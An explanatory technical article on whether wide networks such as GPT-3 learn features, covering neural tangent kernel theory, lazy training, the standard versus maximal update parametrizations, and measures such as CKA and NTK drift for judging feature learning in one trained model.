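# Do large language models such as GPT-3 learn features, and how can it be tested?

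## What is feature learning, and why might GPT-3 lack it?

Feature learning happens when training changes a neural network's internal descriptions of its inputs to suit its task. Many researchers credit it with the success of deep learning. But between 2018 and 2020, theorists proved that a very wide network can fit its training data without learning features, and that this is what happens to networks set up in the usual way as their width grows toward infinity. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, is very wide, but it is not obvious whether these results apply to it or how to check.

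### Networks and their representations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (one common choice turns negative sums into zero). The width of a layer, n, is its number of units. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the list of n numbers that a hidden layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input.

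Before training, a program sets each weight to a random value drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. These starting values are called the random initialization. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. The program measures the network's error on some training examples and calculates, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. A number called the learning rate sets the size of the steps.

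Engineers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further on a smaller dataset for one task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) skipped fine-tuning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Instead, they put a handful of worked examples in the model's input text and let it continue. They called this "in-context learning". It doesn't change the weights, so it is not feature learning in the sense discussed here, and GPT-3 could only have learned features in pretraining.

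GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable parameters, in 96 layers of width 12,288. It is the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, and the smallest has 12 layers of width 768. GPT-3 is a type of network called a transformer, and Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) explain in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* that a transformer's "width" can mean the size of the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer adds to), of the feedforward layers, or of the vectors inside each attention head (the component that carries information from one word to another). The figure of 12,288 is the size of the residual stream. The vectors inside the heads are far shorter, with 64 numbers in the smallest model and 128 in the version with 13 billion parameters. A theory in which every width tends to infinity therefore fits some parts of such a model better than others.

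### One term, two meanings

Theorists and interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, both talk about feature learning and mean different things by it.

Theorists use "features" to mean a network's representation, whatever it contains. A network learns features if training moves its representations away from their values at initialization. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the definition of feature learning as much debated but reports that everyone accepts this movement as the minimum requirement. The minimum does not require that a person could understand the learned representations.

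Besides movement, an interpretability researcher looks for a unit, or a direction (a weighted combination of units), whose value tracks a meaningful property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a photograph contains a car. The network has learned that feature if training produced the unit or direction.

Training might stretch or rotate a representation a great deal without making any unit more meaningful. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London and colleagues make a related criticism of existing theories, which in their experiments mostly measure how strongly features change rather than how good the changed features are. Conversely, a test can detect a feature that training did not create. A random network contains many units that happen to respond slightly more to cars than to other things, and a weighted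 sum of enough of them can pick out the cars in a given set of photographs, even though no unit has changed. A researcher who reads some property out of a trained network therefore needs to run the same test on an untrained control with the same architecture and random weights.

The two senses are related. If no unit changes during training, then any unit that detects cars afterwards must have detected them at initialization, by luck. That is hard to believe for anything as complicated as a car or a relative clause. So a proof that representations don't change during training would count against the view that training builds meaningful units, though a proof that they do change would not establish it.

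### How a network can learn while its units stand still

A network can fit its data even while its hidden units keep their random initial values, because its output is a sum over very many units.

Take a hidden layer of n units with values x₁, …, xₙ, each of size about 1, and give each unit an output weight v₁, …, vₙ that is +1 or −1 at random. Let the output be

f = (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ) / √n.

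Dividing by √n keeps the output at a moderate size, since n terms with random signs mostly cancel and add up to about √n. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1. Gradient descent raises each unit with weight +1 by 1/√n and lowers each unit with weight −1 by 1/√n. These changes all increase the output, so they don't cancel, and together they add n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1.

For the output to rise by 1, each unit moves by 0.1 if there are 100 units and by 0.01 if there are 10,000. (In a real network, the output weights also shift a little and contribute to this rise.) In the limit of infinite width, the output changes as much as the task requires while no individual unit changes. The same calculation gives about 0.009 per unit at GPT-3's width, but this is not an estimate for GPT-3, because the calculation only shows how the shift shrinks as width grows. The size of the shift at any one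 width also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

One small exception is the combination of units that forms the output, which moves by 1. This matters to anyone who looks for features in directions rather than in single units.

Instead of learning features, such a network acts as a kernel method, an older technique in machine learning. A kernel is a fixed function K(x, x′) that gives a similarity score for any two inputs. To make a prediction for a new input, a kernel method compares it with every training example and adds up the scores, each multiplied by a coefficient. Training sets the coefficients but doesn't change the scores, so two sentences that are scored as unrelated before training are still scored that way afterward.

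A very wide network ends up in the same position because its weights, like its units, barely move. Over a short enough stretch any smooth curve is close to a straight line, so the output responds to each weight with a slope that stays as it was at initialization. Consider one step of gradient descent on a training example x′. Each weight moves in proportion to its slope at x′. The effect on the output for some other input x is then the sum, over all weights, of the slope at x times the slope at x′. That sum is a similarity score, large when the same weights matter to both inputs, and for squared error the step comes to

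change in f(x) = −(learning rate) × K(x, x′) × (error at x′).

This K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Any network has one at each moment of training, but in a very wide network the kernel stays the same from start to finish, so its measure of similarity between inputs is always the one set by the random initial weights.

### How the question arose

In June 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the hidden layers of a simple network grow infinitely wide, the kernel settles to a fixed function and stays constant during training. They also trained networks of width 500 and width 10,000 on a toy problem for 200 steps. The kernel of the narrower networks grew noticeably, while that of the wider ones stayed almost fixed. In a remark on their proof, they noted that each hidden unit changes less as width increases,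 though the collective change remains significant. The result helped theorists because the mathematics of kernel methods is well understood, unlike that of deep networks.

Six months later, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called the phenomenon "lazy training" and disputed its cause, attributing it to the scale of a model's output rather than the model's size. For almost any model whose output starts near zero, multiplying that output by a large constant α means the weights need to move only by about 1/α to produce the required change. The model then behaves like a straight-line approximation of itself, however few units it has. Widening a network under a common choice of scaling has the same effect as increasing α, even if nobody intended it.

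Chizat and colleagues also tested how well lazy training works. In one experiment, they trained a small network to fit a target function built from three units. When the initial weights were small, the network's units aligned with those three. With large initial weights, the units barely moved, and the network fitted the training data but did worse on new data. An expanded version of the paper added convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, which were also less accurate when trained lazily. The researchers concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning. Their results are decent evidence about image networks of moderate size, but they don't settle the question for language models.

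When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size across the eight models. This seemed to conflict with the theory. If extra width pushes a network towards a fixed kernel, and a fixed kernel hurts performance, the largest models should have shown some sign of the harm.

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (November 2020), Yang and Hu examined the standard parametrization (SP). This is the common practice of giving initial weights a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs a unit receives and using one learning rate for every layer. They showed that as width tends to infinity, such a network either blows up numerically or, if the learning rate shrinks fast enough to prevent that, becomes a kernel method. They also described what this would mean for pretraining. Suppose an engineer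 replaces the last layer of a pretrained network and trains only the new layer. If the frozen representations are in effect the random ones from initialization, the pretraining was wasted. Yang and Hu argue that the same holds if the engineer fine-tunes the whole network.

Since pretraining obviously helps models such as BERT, an earlier language model from Google, they took this as "a fatal weakness" of the kernel theory, not as a discovery about BERT. They add in a footnote that the result concerns the infinite limit and does not contradict the feature learning that people observe in finite networks with the standard parametrization. The inference is a little weaker for GPT-3, because in-context use keeps the model's last layer and changes no weights. A model that had fitted next-word prediction with a fixed kernel would therefore not lose its pretraining in the way the argument describes.

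Yang and Hu also showed that large width does not in itself prevent feature learning. They proposed a different scaling rule, the maximal update parametrization (μP), under which representations keep changing however wide the network becomes. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and American states are mixed together at random. In a feature-learning network of width 64, the cities begin to separate from the states, and in the infinitely wide version they separate clearly. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, a plain-language account of the work, says that many researchers had come to believe that large width destroys feature learning, and it names GPT and BERT as models to which the new rule might apply. In 2026, Simon and colleagues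 described it as widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

None of this settled what happens in a network trained in the ordinary way. In 2021, a post titled *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* brought the argument to a wider audience on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. ("GP" stands for Gaussian process, a related limit that amounts to training only the last layer of a random network.) According to the post, kernel models tend to match real networks on simple tasks but fall behind as the tasks become more complex. A commenter asked whether feature learning should then break down in ordinary networks as they scale up, or whether the extra training data counteracts this.

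One reply was that engineers add depth as well as width, and that a network approaches the kernel limit only as the ratio of depth to width approaches zero. But from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, width grew sixteenfold and depth only eightfold, so the ratio fell from 1/64 to 1/128. By this measure, the largest model is slightly closer to the kernel limit than the smallest.

Asking whether GPT-3 learns features raises three questions. The first is what the theory predicts, and for which rules of scaling the initial weights and learning rates. The second is whether real training meets the theory's conditions. Yang and Hu let width go to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed, whereas GPT-3 has a finite width and a long training run. The third is what would count as evidence either way. OpenAI published GPT-3's test scores but not its weights, and finding that a representation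 has changed during training is different from finding a unit that responds to cars.

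## What does infinite-width theory predict?

In theory, whether a very wide network learns features depends on how its initial weights and learning rates change with its width. Yang and Hu classified a large family of these scaling rules. They proved that under every usable rule, as width tends to infinity, either training changes the network's representations or the network becomes a kernel method with a fixed kernel.

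### Rules for widening a network

The proof concerns multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of deep network, in which each layer consists of a matrix of weights W and a nonlinear function φ, called the activation function. Suppose such a network has one or more hidden layers of width n and a single output. An engineer who wants to widen it has to decide how large the weights should be at the start and how fast they should train. In an abc-parametrization, powers of n settle both matters:

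- The exponent a sets a multiplier. The layer uses the weights W = w/nᵃ, and gradient descent adjusts w.
- The exponent b sets the initialization. Each entry of w starts as a random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/nᵇ.
- The exponent c sets the learning rate, which is η/nᶜ for some constant η that does not depend on width.

Each layer has its own a and b, and all layers share c. The initial standard deviation of W is 1/nᵃ⁺ᵇ, which depends only on the sum of a and b, but how that sum is split affects training. The gradient for w contains one factor of 1/nᵃ, and any change in w is multiplied by 1/nᵃ again to give the change in W. The multiplier therefore shrinks each update to W by a factor of n²ᵃ, so a in effect gives each layer its own learning rate.

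Many of these rules are useless, so the classification covers only those that are stable and nontrivial. Yang and Hu call a rule stable if the units' values are of order 1 at initialization, meaning they neither grow nor shrink as n increases, and if neither these values nor the output grow without bound as n increases during training. Unstable rules cause trouble in practice because large models use 16-bit numbers, which overflow easily. A rule is trivial if its learning rate is so small that, in the limit, training never changes the output.

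### The dichotomy

Yang and Hu define feature learning by changes in the last hidden layer (their Definition 3.5). A parametrization "admits feature learning" if the root-mean-square change in that layer's unit values stays above some positive constant as n tends to infinity. This must hold for at least one input, one number of training steps and one training routine (a choice of data, error function and η).

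The same definition covers the feature kernel, which is the table of similarities between representations. For two inputs s and s′, with unit values xᵢ(s) and xᵢ(s′), the entry is

F(s, s′) = (x₁(s)x₁(s′) + … + xₙ(s)xₙ(s′)) / n.

A parametrization evolves the feature kernel if training changes some entry of the kernel by an amount that does not vanish with width. Yang and Hu proved that a stable and nontrivial parametrization does this if and only if it learns features. Evolving the kernel seems like a stronger requirement because rotating all the representations together could change every unit while leaving all the similarities the same. A new output layer trained on the rotated representations would do no better than one trained on the originals.

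They also found a single number, r, that determines the outcome. Write A and B for the output layer's values of a and b. Then

r = min(A + B, 2A + c) + c − 1 + m,

where m is the smallest value of 2a among the hidden layers, after adding 1 to the value for the first layer. In the last hidden layer, a typical unit changes by about 1/nʳ during training.

The formula multiplies the factors that make up a unit's change. The gradient reaching a hidden layer is about as large as the output weights. The initial part of these weights has size 1/nᴬ⁺ᴮ, and the part acquired in training has size 1/n²ᴬ⁺ᶜ. The larger part dominates, so the formula takes the smaller exponent. The learning rate contributes c and the multiplier contributes 2a. The −1 comes from summing n terms that mostly share a sign. The first layer sums over the original input, whose length does not grow with n, so its extra 1 cancels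 the −1.

If r is negative, the units blow up. Two further conditions, A + B + r ≥ 1 and 2A + c ≥ 1, keep the output from blowing up during training, and a stable rule is nontrivial when at least one of them holds with equality. The remaining rules divide as follows:

- If r = 0, the network learns features.
- If r > 0, the network is in the kernel regime. Each training step changes the output by a fixed kernel multiplied by the learning rate and the slope of the error.

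Yang and Hu call this result the Dynamical Dichotomy. It isn't true by definition, because they define the kernel regime by how the output evolves, not by the absence of feature learning. A network could in principle have both properties or neither, and a two-layer network with no activation function does have both if only its first layer trains. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that φ is nonlinear. It also implies that intermediate behaviour, such as a kernel method with a few correction terms, can't occur in the limit.

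Yang and Hu call their definition of feature learning "rather weak", since it requires features to change in only one scenario and ignores whether the changed features are useful. They add that their proofs show that features change in much more general scenarios.

A greater difficulty for real networks is that r describes how the change in features scales with width, not how large it is at a given width. If every unit moves by 0.001 at all widths, the parametrization learns features. A stable parametrization with r = 0.1 is classed as a kernel parametrization, although 1/n⁰·¹ is still 0.39 at GPT-3's width of 12,288. Depending on the constants, a network of that width in the kernel class could change its representations far more than one in the feature-learning class.

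### One gradient step under two rules

The earlier calculation assumed that the output had to rise by 1, which meant that each unit moved by 1/√n. The same factor follows directly from gradient descent.

Take a network with one hidden layer, whose input s is a single number. Unit i has an input weight uᵢ, an output weight vᵢ and the value xᵢ = φ(uᵢs). All the weights start as random draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The NTK parametrization, which Jacot and colleagues used, keeps the learning rate constant and divides the output by √n:

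f(s) = (v₁x₁ + … + vₙxₙ) / √n.

Suppose the network takes one step on a training input s₀ with a learning rate of 1. Let g be the slope of the error with respect to the output, which is of order 1, and let φ′ be the slope of the activation function. The slope of the output with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ × φ′(uᵢs₀) × s₀/√n, and gradient descent changes uᵢ by −g times this amount. For any input s, the number uᵢs that enters the activation function therefore changes by

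−g × s₀ × s × vᵢ × φ′(uᵢs₀) / √n.

Everything here except √n is of order 1, so each unit changes by an amount of order 1/√n. The factor 1/√n is about 0.036 at width 768, four times the 0.009 at width 12,288.

The mean-field parametrization divides the output by n instead of √n and uses a learning rate proportional to n. The slope of the output with respect to uᵢ then contains a factor of 1/n, which the learning rate cancels, so each unit changes by order 1 at any width. The output is now an average of the units' contributions, so it can change by order 1 only if the typical contribution does too.

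With a learning rate of exactly n, one step of mean-field training replaces uᵢ with uᵢ − g × s₀ × vᵢ × φ′(uᵢs₀) and vᵢ with vᵢ − g × φ(uᵢs₀). Neither formula contains the width. An infinitely wide network is thus a probability distribution over pairs (u, v), and each training step transforms that distribution. Yang and Hu's general method, Tensor Programs, extends this to deeper networks and later steps. It treats the units of a layer as roughly independent draws from one distribution and calculates how training changes the distribution.

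In both the NTK and mean-field parametrizations, a training step changes the output by order 1. This change has three parts: the old output weights times the change in the units, the change in the output weights times the old units, and the product of the two changes. The first two parts are proportional to the learning rate and depend only on the network's state before the step. The third is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Under the NTK parametrization, each output weight and each unit changes by about 1/√n, where n is the width, so the third part is n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) / √n = 1/√n, which vanishes as n grows. The first two parts form a kernel update, and since the weights barely move, the kernel is the same at the next step. Under the mean-field parametrization, the third part is of order 1, so no fixed kernel can describe the training.

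The feature kernel F also stays fixed in the NTK case. Write Δxᵢ for the change in unit i. The change in F(s, s′) is then the average over all units of

Δxᵢ(s) xᵢ(s′) + xᵢ(s) Δxᵢ(s′) + Δxᵢ(s) Δxᵢ(s′).

If Δxᵢ is of order 1/√n, the average is at most of order 1/√n, and in the limit every similarity keeps its initial value. The output can still change because it is a sum over n units divided by √n, whereas F is a sum divided by n. If Δxᵢ is of order 1, the average does not shrink as n grows, and F changes.

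### Why the standard parametrization gives a kernel

In SP, a = 0 everywhere, and weights beyond the first layer start with standard deviation 1/√n. Yang and Hu explain its behaviour with a small example network that has two hidden layers and no activation functions. The first hidden layer has values hⱼ, the matrix W maps them to the second hidden layer's values kᵢ, and the output weights Vᵢ give the output f = V₁k₁ + … + Vₙkₙ. Only W is trained, with learning rate λ.

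The slope of f with respect to the entry of W that connects hⱼ to kᵢ is Vᵢhⱼ. After one step, kᵢ has changed by

−λ × g × Vᵢ × (h₁² + … + hₙ²).

The sum of the squares of the hⱼ is of order n, because each hⱼ is of order 1. The change in f is the sum over units of each unit's change times Vᵢ. The squares of the Vᵢ sum to about 1, so f changes by order λn. A stable output therefore requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n. With that learning rate, kᵢ changes by an amount proportional to Vᵢ, which is of order 1/√n, so r = 1/2 and the network is in the kernel regime.

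Suppose an engineer insisted on feature learning and set λ proportional to 1/√n. Each unit would then move by order 1, but the output would move by order √n, a factor of about 111 at width 12,288. SP thus forces a choice between a stable output and changing features. The theorem extends this to any fixed number of hidden layers and to nonlinear networks. (With only one hidden layer, the outcome is more extreme, and in the limit only the output layer trains.)

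Microsoft Research attributes the problem to a difference between random and trained weights. When random weights multiply a layer's values, the n products mostly cancel, as in the earlier example. But gradient descent uses the values in the layer below to compute each weight change, so when similar values pass through the layer again, the products tend to share a sign and add up to order n. The standard initialization is scaled only for sums whose terms mostly cancel.

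Yang and Hu tested the prediction about learning rates by training networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. As the width n increased, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n under SP and stayed constant under μP. This experiment doesn't show whether the learning rates in GPT-3's training followed the 1/n rule.

### How μP changes the scaling

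Dividing the output by √n solves the problem in the two-layer example. This makes the output weights effectively of size 1/n instead of 1/√n. With a constant learning rate, kᵢ changes by order n × (1/n) = 1. The output adds up n such changes, each multiplied by a weight of size 1/n, so it also changes by order 1. Chizat and colleagues did the opposite to produce lazy training, multiplying a model's output by a large constant.

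The first layer needs a second correction. The gradient that reaches it is of order 1/n per unit, and because the input has a fixed length, there is no sum over n terms to offset this. With a constant learning rate, the first layer would stay fixed while later layers learned features. μP therefore multiplies the first layer's w by √n and shrinks the initial values of w by the same factor, so the layer's weights start at the same size as before but train n times faster.

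In terms of the weights the network actually uses, μP scales the learning rate like n for the first layer and 1/n for the output layer, keeps it constant for the hidden layers in between, and starts the output weights √n times smaller than in SP. The exponents for the main parametrizations are as follows.

| | SP, learning rate ∝ 1/n | NTK | Mean-field (one hidden layer) | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
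| a: first, middle, output layers | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, none, 1 | −½, 0, ½ |
| b: first, middle, output layers | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, none, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
| c | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| r | ½ (two or more hidden layers) | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Infinite-width limit | kernel | kernel | feature learning | feature learning |

With one hidden layer, μP and the mean-field parametrization are the same rule in different notation. For deeper networks, Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable rule, up to such changes of notation, that meets two conditions. Training each layer must contribute to the representations and the output by an amount that does not vanish as width grows, and the initial output weights must help turn changed features into a changed output. This is why they call the update "maximal".

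Under any stable, nontrivial rule that gives feature learning (r = 0), the initial output tends to zero as width grows, and in the limit the learned function does not depend on the random draw of initial weights. Two infinitely wide μP networks trained on the same data in the same order would therefore give identical answers. In the NTK limit, the initial output is random, and some of that randomness can remain after training.

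### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu first compared their formulas with networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, averaged over 100 random initializations, and the two agreed well. They could do this for only a few training steps, because the computation needed to calculate the limit exactly for a nonlinear network grows exponentially with the number of steps. For experiments on real data, they used networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. The infinite-width μP limit of such a network can be trained on a computer because it behaves exactly like a finite network with as many hidden units as inputs and outputs combined.

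The language experiment used Word2Vec. The network receives the average of the words surrounding a gap and learns to tell the missing word from words drawn at random. Each word's representation in the hidden layer is then used as its vector. The researchers trained on two extracts from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia. Text8 has 100 million characters and a vocabulary of 71,291 words, and the larger extract, fil9, has a vocabulary of 142,276. They tested the vectors on analogies. To answer "what is to queen as man is to woman?", the program adds the vectors for "queen" and "man", subtracts the one for "woman" and picks the word that best matches the result.

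| Network | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| μP, width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| μP, width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| μP, infinite width | 43.31% | 56.45% |
| NTK, infinite width | about 0% | about 0% |

The zeros come from a calculation, not a trained model. In the NTK limit, each word keeps the random vector it had at initialization, so the program effectively picks an answer at random from the whole vocabulary. Word2Vec is an extreme case because the network receives each word as a separate input, so any similarity between the vectors for "king" and "queen" has to come from training. A kernel method would do better with informative inputs, such as photographs. But language models also receive words or word fragments as separate inputs, so this case is more relevant to them than most image experiments are.

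The other experiment, which was more favourable to kernel methods, used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The network is given one labelled drawing of each of five characters and must then sort new drawings into the five classes, so random guessing has an accuracy of 20%. Yang and Hu pretrained the networks with MAML, a method that searches for initial weights that adapt quickly. In each round, MAML trains a copy of the network on a small sorting task for one gradient step, measures the copy's errors on new drawings and adjusts the original weights to reduce those errors. At test time, the network took 20 gradient steps on the five labelled drawings.

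The infinitely wide μP network reached 66.42% accuracy, compared with 41.68% for its counterpart in the kernel limit. Neither has an activation function, so both can represent only linear functions of the pixels, and the gap of almost 25 points must come from how they learn. With a nonlinear activation function, the NTK still reached only 47.82%, and the kernel variant that trains just the last layer reached 47.60%. Even a μP network with two hidden units did better, at 55.34%.

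The Omniglot figures are weaker evidence that more width helps. Accuracy rose to 64.54% at width 8 and 66.21% at width 32, but was only about 0.2 points higher at infinite width. The error margins are also too narrow, because the researchers discarded runs more than one standard deviation from the mean. This matters for differences of a tenth of a point, but hardly for gaps of 19 points or more.

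These experiments are good evidence that the kernel limit is a poor model of learning on tasks that depend on representations. They provide much less evidence about deep networks. According to the follow-up paper *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features*, nobody had yet shown that the μP limit closes the gap between kernel methods and ordinary finite networks for deep nonlinear perceptrons, because the limit was too hard to compute. The paper proposes a different feature-learning limit, the π-limit, that avoids this problem.

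### Where the theorem applies

The dichotomy holds for multilayer perceptrons trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on one or a few examples at a time. The result assumes that the activation function is either tanh (an S-shaped curve) or a smooth version of the function that turns negative sums into zero. It also assumes that the number of training steps, the number of layers and the length of the input stay fixed while width tends to infinity.

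Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for most other nonlinear functions. The networks in their Word2Vec and Omniglot experiments have no activation function, so the theorem does not cover them, and the researchers worked out their limits separately. The Word2Vec networks also fit poorly with the assumption of a short input, because their vocabulary is about 70 times larger than the width of the widest finite network. That network's scores were still close to those of the limit, which suggests that the assumption need not hold strictly.

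The condition on training time matters more. The theorem applies when width is very large compared with anything that accumulates over training. A network that changes by 1/√n in one step might change a great deal over hundreds of thousands of steps. Yang and Hu defend the condition by citing evidence that, with a fixed computing budget, it is better to train a larger model for a shorter time. But they also mention a simplified model by Lewkowycz and colleagues in which a large learning rate takes a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of its width. This is consistent with the theorem because the number of steps still tends to infinity, but it grows very slowly, and the natural logarithm of GPT-3's width, 12,288, is only 9.4.

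Most large networks are trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam rather than SGD. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. In *Tensor Programs IVb*, Yang and Littwin (2023) showed that the same dichotomy holds for Adam and for any other optimizer that processes the gradient entry by entry, so Adam does not rescue feature learning by enlarging small gradients. The main difference is in the kernel regime. The output still evolves without any change in the features, but each step is no longer proportional to the slope of the error, so Yang and Littwin describe the "kernel" as nonlinear.

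The two-layer example shows how the exponents change under Adam. Adam's first step depends almost only on the sign of each slope, so every entry of W moves by the learning rate λ. The change in each unit kᵢ is a sum of n terms with the same sign, so it is of order λn. Under SP, the output sums n of these changes with weights of size 1/√n, again with matching signs, so it moves by order λn√n. To keep the output stable, λ must shrink like 1/(n√n), and each unit then moves by order 1/√n, as with SGD. If the output weights have size 1/n, as in μP, a learning rate proportional to 1/n moves both the units and the output by order 1.

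Yang and Littwin also derived the NTK and μP limits for practically any architecture, not just the multilayer perceptrons covered in the earlier paper. This brings the theory closer to transformers trained with Adam, though it still holds training time fixed as width grows.

No version of the theory can classify a single network. The exponents a, b and c describe how a series of networks changes with width, and one network of width 12,288 belongs to many such series. If each layer may have its own constant factor, the same initial weights and learning rates can be described as either SP or μP by choosing suitable constants. In the Omniglot experiment, for example, Yang and Hu tuned the size of the initial weights separately at each width, and they note that their results for finite μP networks therefore also represent finite SP networks. SP and μP give different predictions for how a model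 changes as it gets wider, but a researcher can't determine r from one trained model.

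## How can feature learning be measured in a single finite model?

Infinite-width theory can't classify a single network such as GPT-3, so a researcher has to measure how far training moved its representations. Gradient descent changes every representation at least slightly. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London et al., 2025) reviews the definitions of feature learning that theorists use. Under one, a network learns features if its last hidden layer ever differs from its initial state for some input, which is true of practically every trained network. Another requires the NTK to change by more than some threshold, but the theory doesn't supply a threshold for any particular width.

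Width alone does not determine how far a finite network's units move. When Simon and colleagues repeated Chizat and colleagues' experiment with three target units, they kept the width at 200 and changed only the multiplier on the output. The units lined up with the targets at a multiplier of 0.1 and hardly moved at 30. The result of any measurement also depends on what counts as movement.

### Activations and the feature kernel

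The most direct measure compares the representation of an input x before training, h₀(x), with the one after training, h_T(x):

relative activation change = ‖h_T(x) − h₀(x)‖ / ‖h₀(x)‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The researcher averages the result over many inputs. In the kernel regime, the ratio is of order 1/√n, so it approaches zero as the width n grows. The ratio is essentially the quantity Yang and Hu use to define feature learning.

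The weakness of relative activation change is that it also counts rotations, which don't change what a new output layer could do. Suppose a layer of two units represents two inputs as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training rotates both vectors by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each vector has moved by √2, so the relative activation change is 1.41, but both vectors still have length 1 and meet at a right angle.

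The feature kernel F, the table of inner products between representations divided by width, does not change under rotation. In this example, its entries are ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, both before and after. The corresponding measure is

relative kernel change = ‖F_T − F₀‖ / ‖F₀‖,

where the length of a table is again the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the kernel regime, this too is at most of order 1/√n. Yang and Hu's proof that activations and kernels give the same verdict holds only in the limit. In a single network, as the rotation shows, the two measures can disagree completely.

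A different problem is that the relative kernel change can be large when training only rescales the vectors. If training doubles both vectors, to (2, 0) and (0, 2), every inner product becomes four times as large and the relative kernel change is 3, but the angle between the vectors and the ratio of their lengths stay the same. Such a change often matters little in transformers, because most of them rescale each representation to a standard size before passing it to a layer.

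### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019 for comparing neural networks, removes the effect of scale. The researcher first centres each kernel, which amounts to subtracting the average representation from every representation. For centred kernels K and L,

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other. Doubling the representations multiplies both ⟨K, L⟩ and ‖L‖ by four, so CKA stays at 1. It also stays at 1 after a rotation. To measure feature learning, a researcher compares the feature kernels before and after training. In the kernel regime, their CKA approaches 1 as width grows.

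CKA needs more than two inputs to measure feature learning, because with two it is 1 whatever training does, unless the two inputs' representations coincide. Suppose a model reads four sentences, one for each combination of topic (sport or music) and language (English or French). One unit is +1 for sport and −1 for music, and another is +1 for English and −1 for French. If training triples the topic unit's values, CKA between the old and new kernels is 0.78. If training also sets the language unit to zero, CKA only falls to 0.71.

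CKA can also miss a new feature almost entirely. Suppose the topic unit starts at ±10 and the language unit at 0, and training then makes the language unit ±1. The language unit now detects language perfectly, but CKA is 0.99995 because directions in which the representations vary a lot dominate the calculation. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that training created no interpretable features.

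The opposite error is also possible. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, trained a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay (a rule that shrinks all the weights at every step). After 200 passes through the data, the network's accuracy was still about 10%, no better than guessing, but CKA with the initial kernel had dropped from 1.0 to 0.20. Uniformly rescaling the representations cannot lower CKA, so the pattern of similarities must also have changed, but without helping the network classify digits.

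In a second test, Nam and colleagues divided the target outputs by a factor α, which should make training lazier as α grows. With α at 0.2, 2 and 20, CKA with the initial kernel was 0.068, 0.041 and 0.052, so it didn't rise steadily with α. The researchers conclude that CKA doesn't track laziness. But possibly even the largest α was too small to keep the kernel close to its initial state, and all three networks had changed almost completely. Either way, CKA values this close to zero can't rank networks by how strongly they learned features.

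### The tangent kernel and the linearized network

Since infinite-width theory says that the NTK stays fixed in the kernel regime, a researcher can check this directly. Göring and colleagues define the strength of feature learning as

NTK drift = 1 − CKA(K₀, K_T),

where K₀ and K_T are the network's tangent kernels before and after training. In the kernel regime, the drift approaches 0.

A related check uses the linearized network, which is the straight-line approximation to the real one. If gⱼ(x) is the initial slope of the output with respect to weight j, and Δθⱼ is the change in that weight during training, then

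f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + g₁(x)Δθ₁ + g₂(x)Δθ₂ + …

The relative error, |f_T(x) − f_lin(x)| / |f_T(x) − f₀(x)|, divides the approximation's error by the total change in the output. It also approaches 0 in the kernel regime.

Both checks concern the output of the whole network, and either can go wrong about its representations. For the two-layer network in the NTK parametrization, with input weights uᵢ, output weights vᵢ and units xᵢ = φ(uᵢs), the tangent kernel is

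K(s, s′) = F(s, s′) + (ss′/n) × (sum over i of vᵢ² φ′(uᵢs) φ′(uᵢs′)).

If an engineer trains only the output weights, the representations don't change, so F stays fixed. The other part of K depends on the output weights, so the NTK can change without any feature learning. The linearized network is exact in this case because the output is linear in the output weights. The linearized network is also exact if the network has no activation function and the engineer trains only the input weights, but then the representations can change by any amount.

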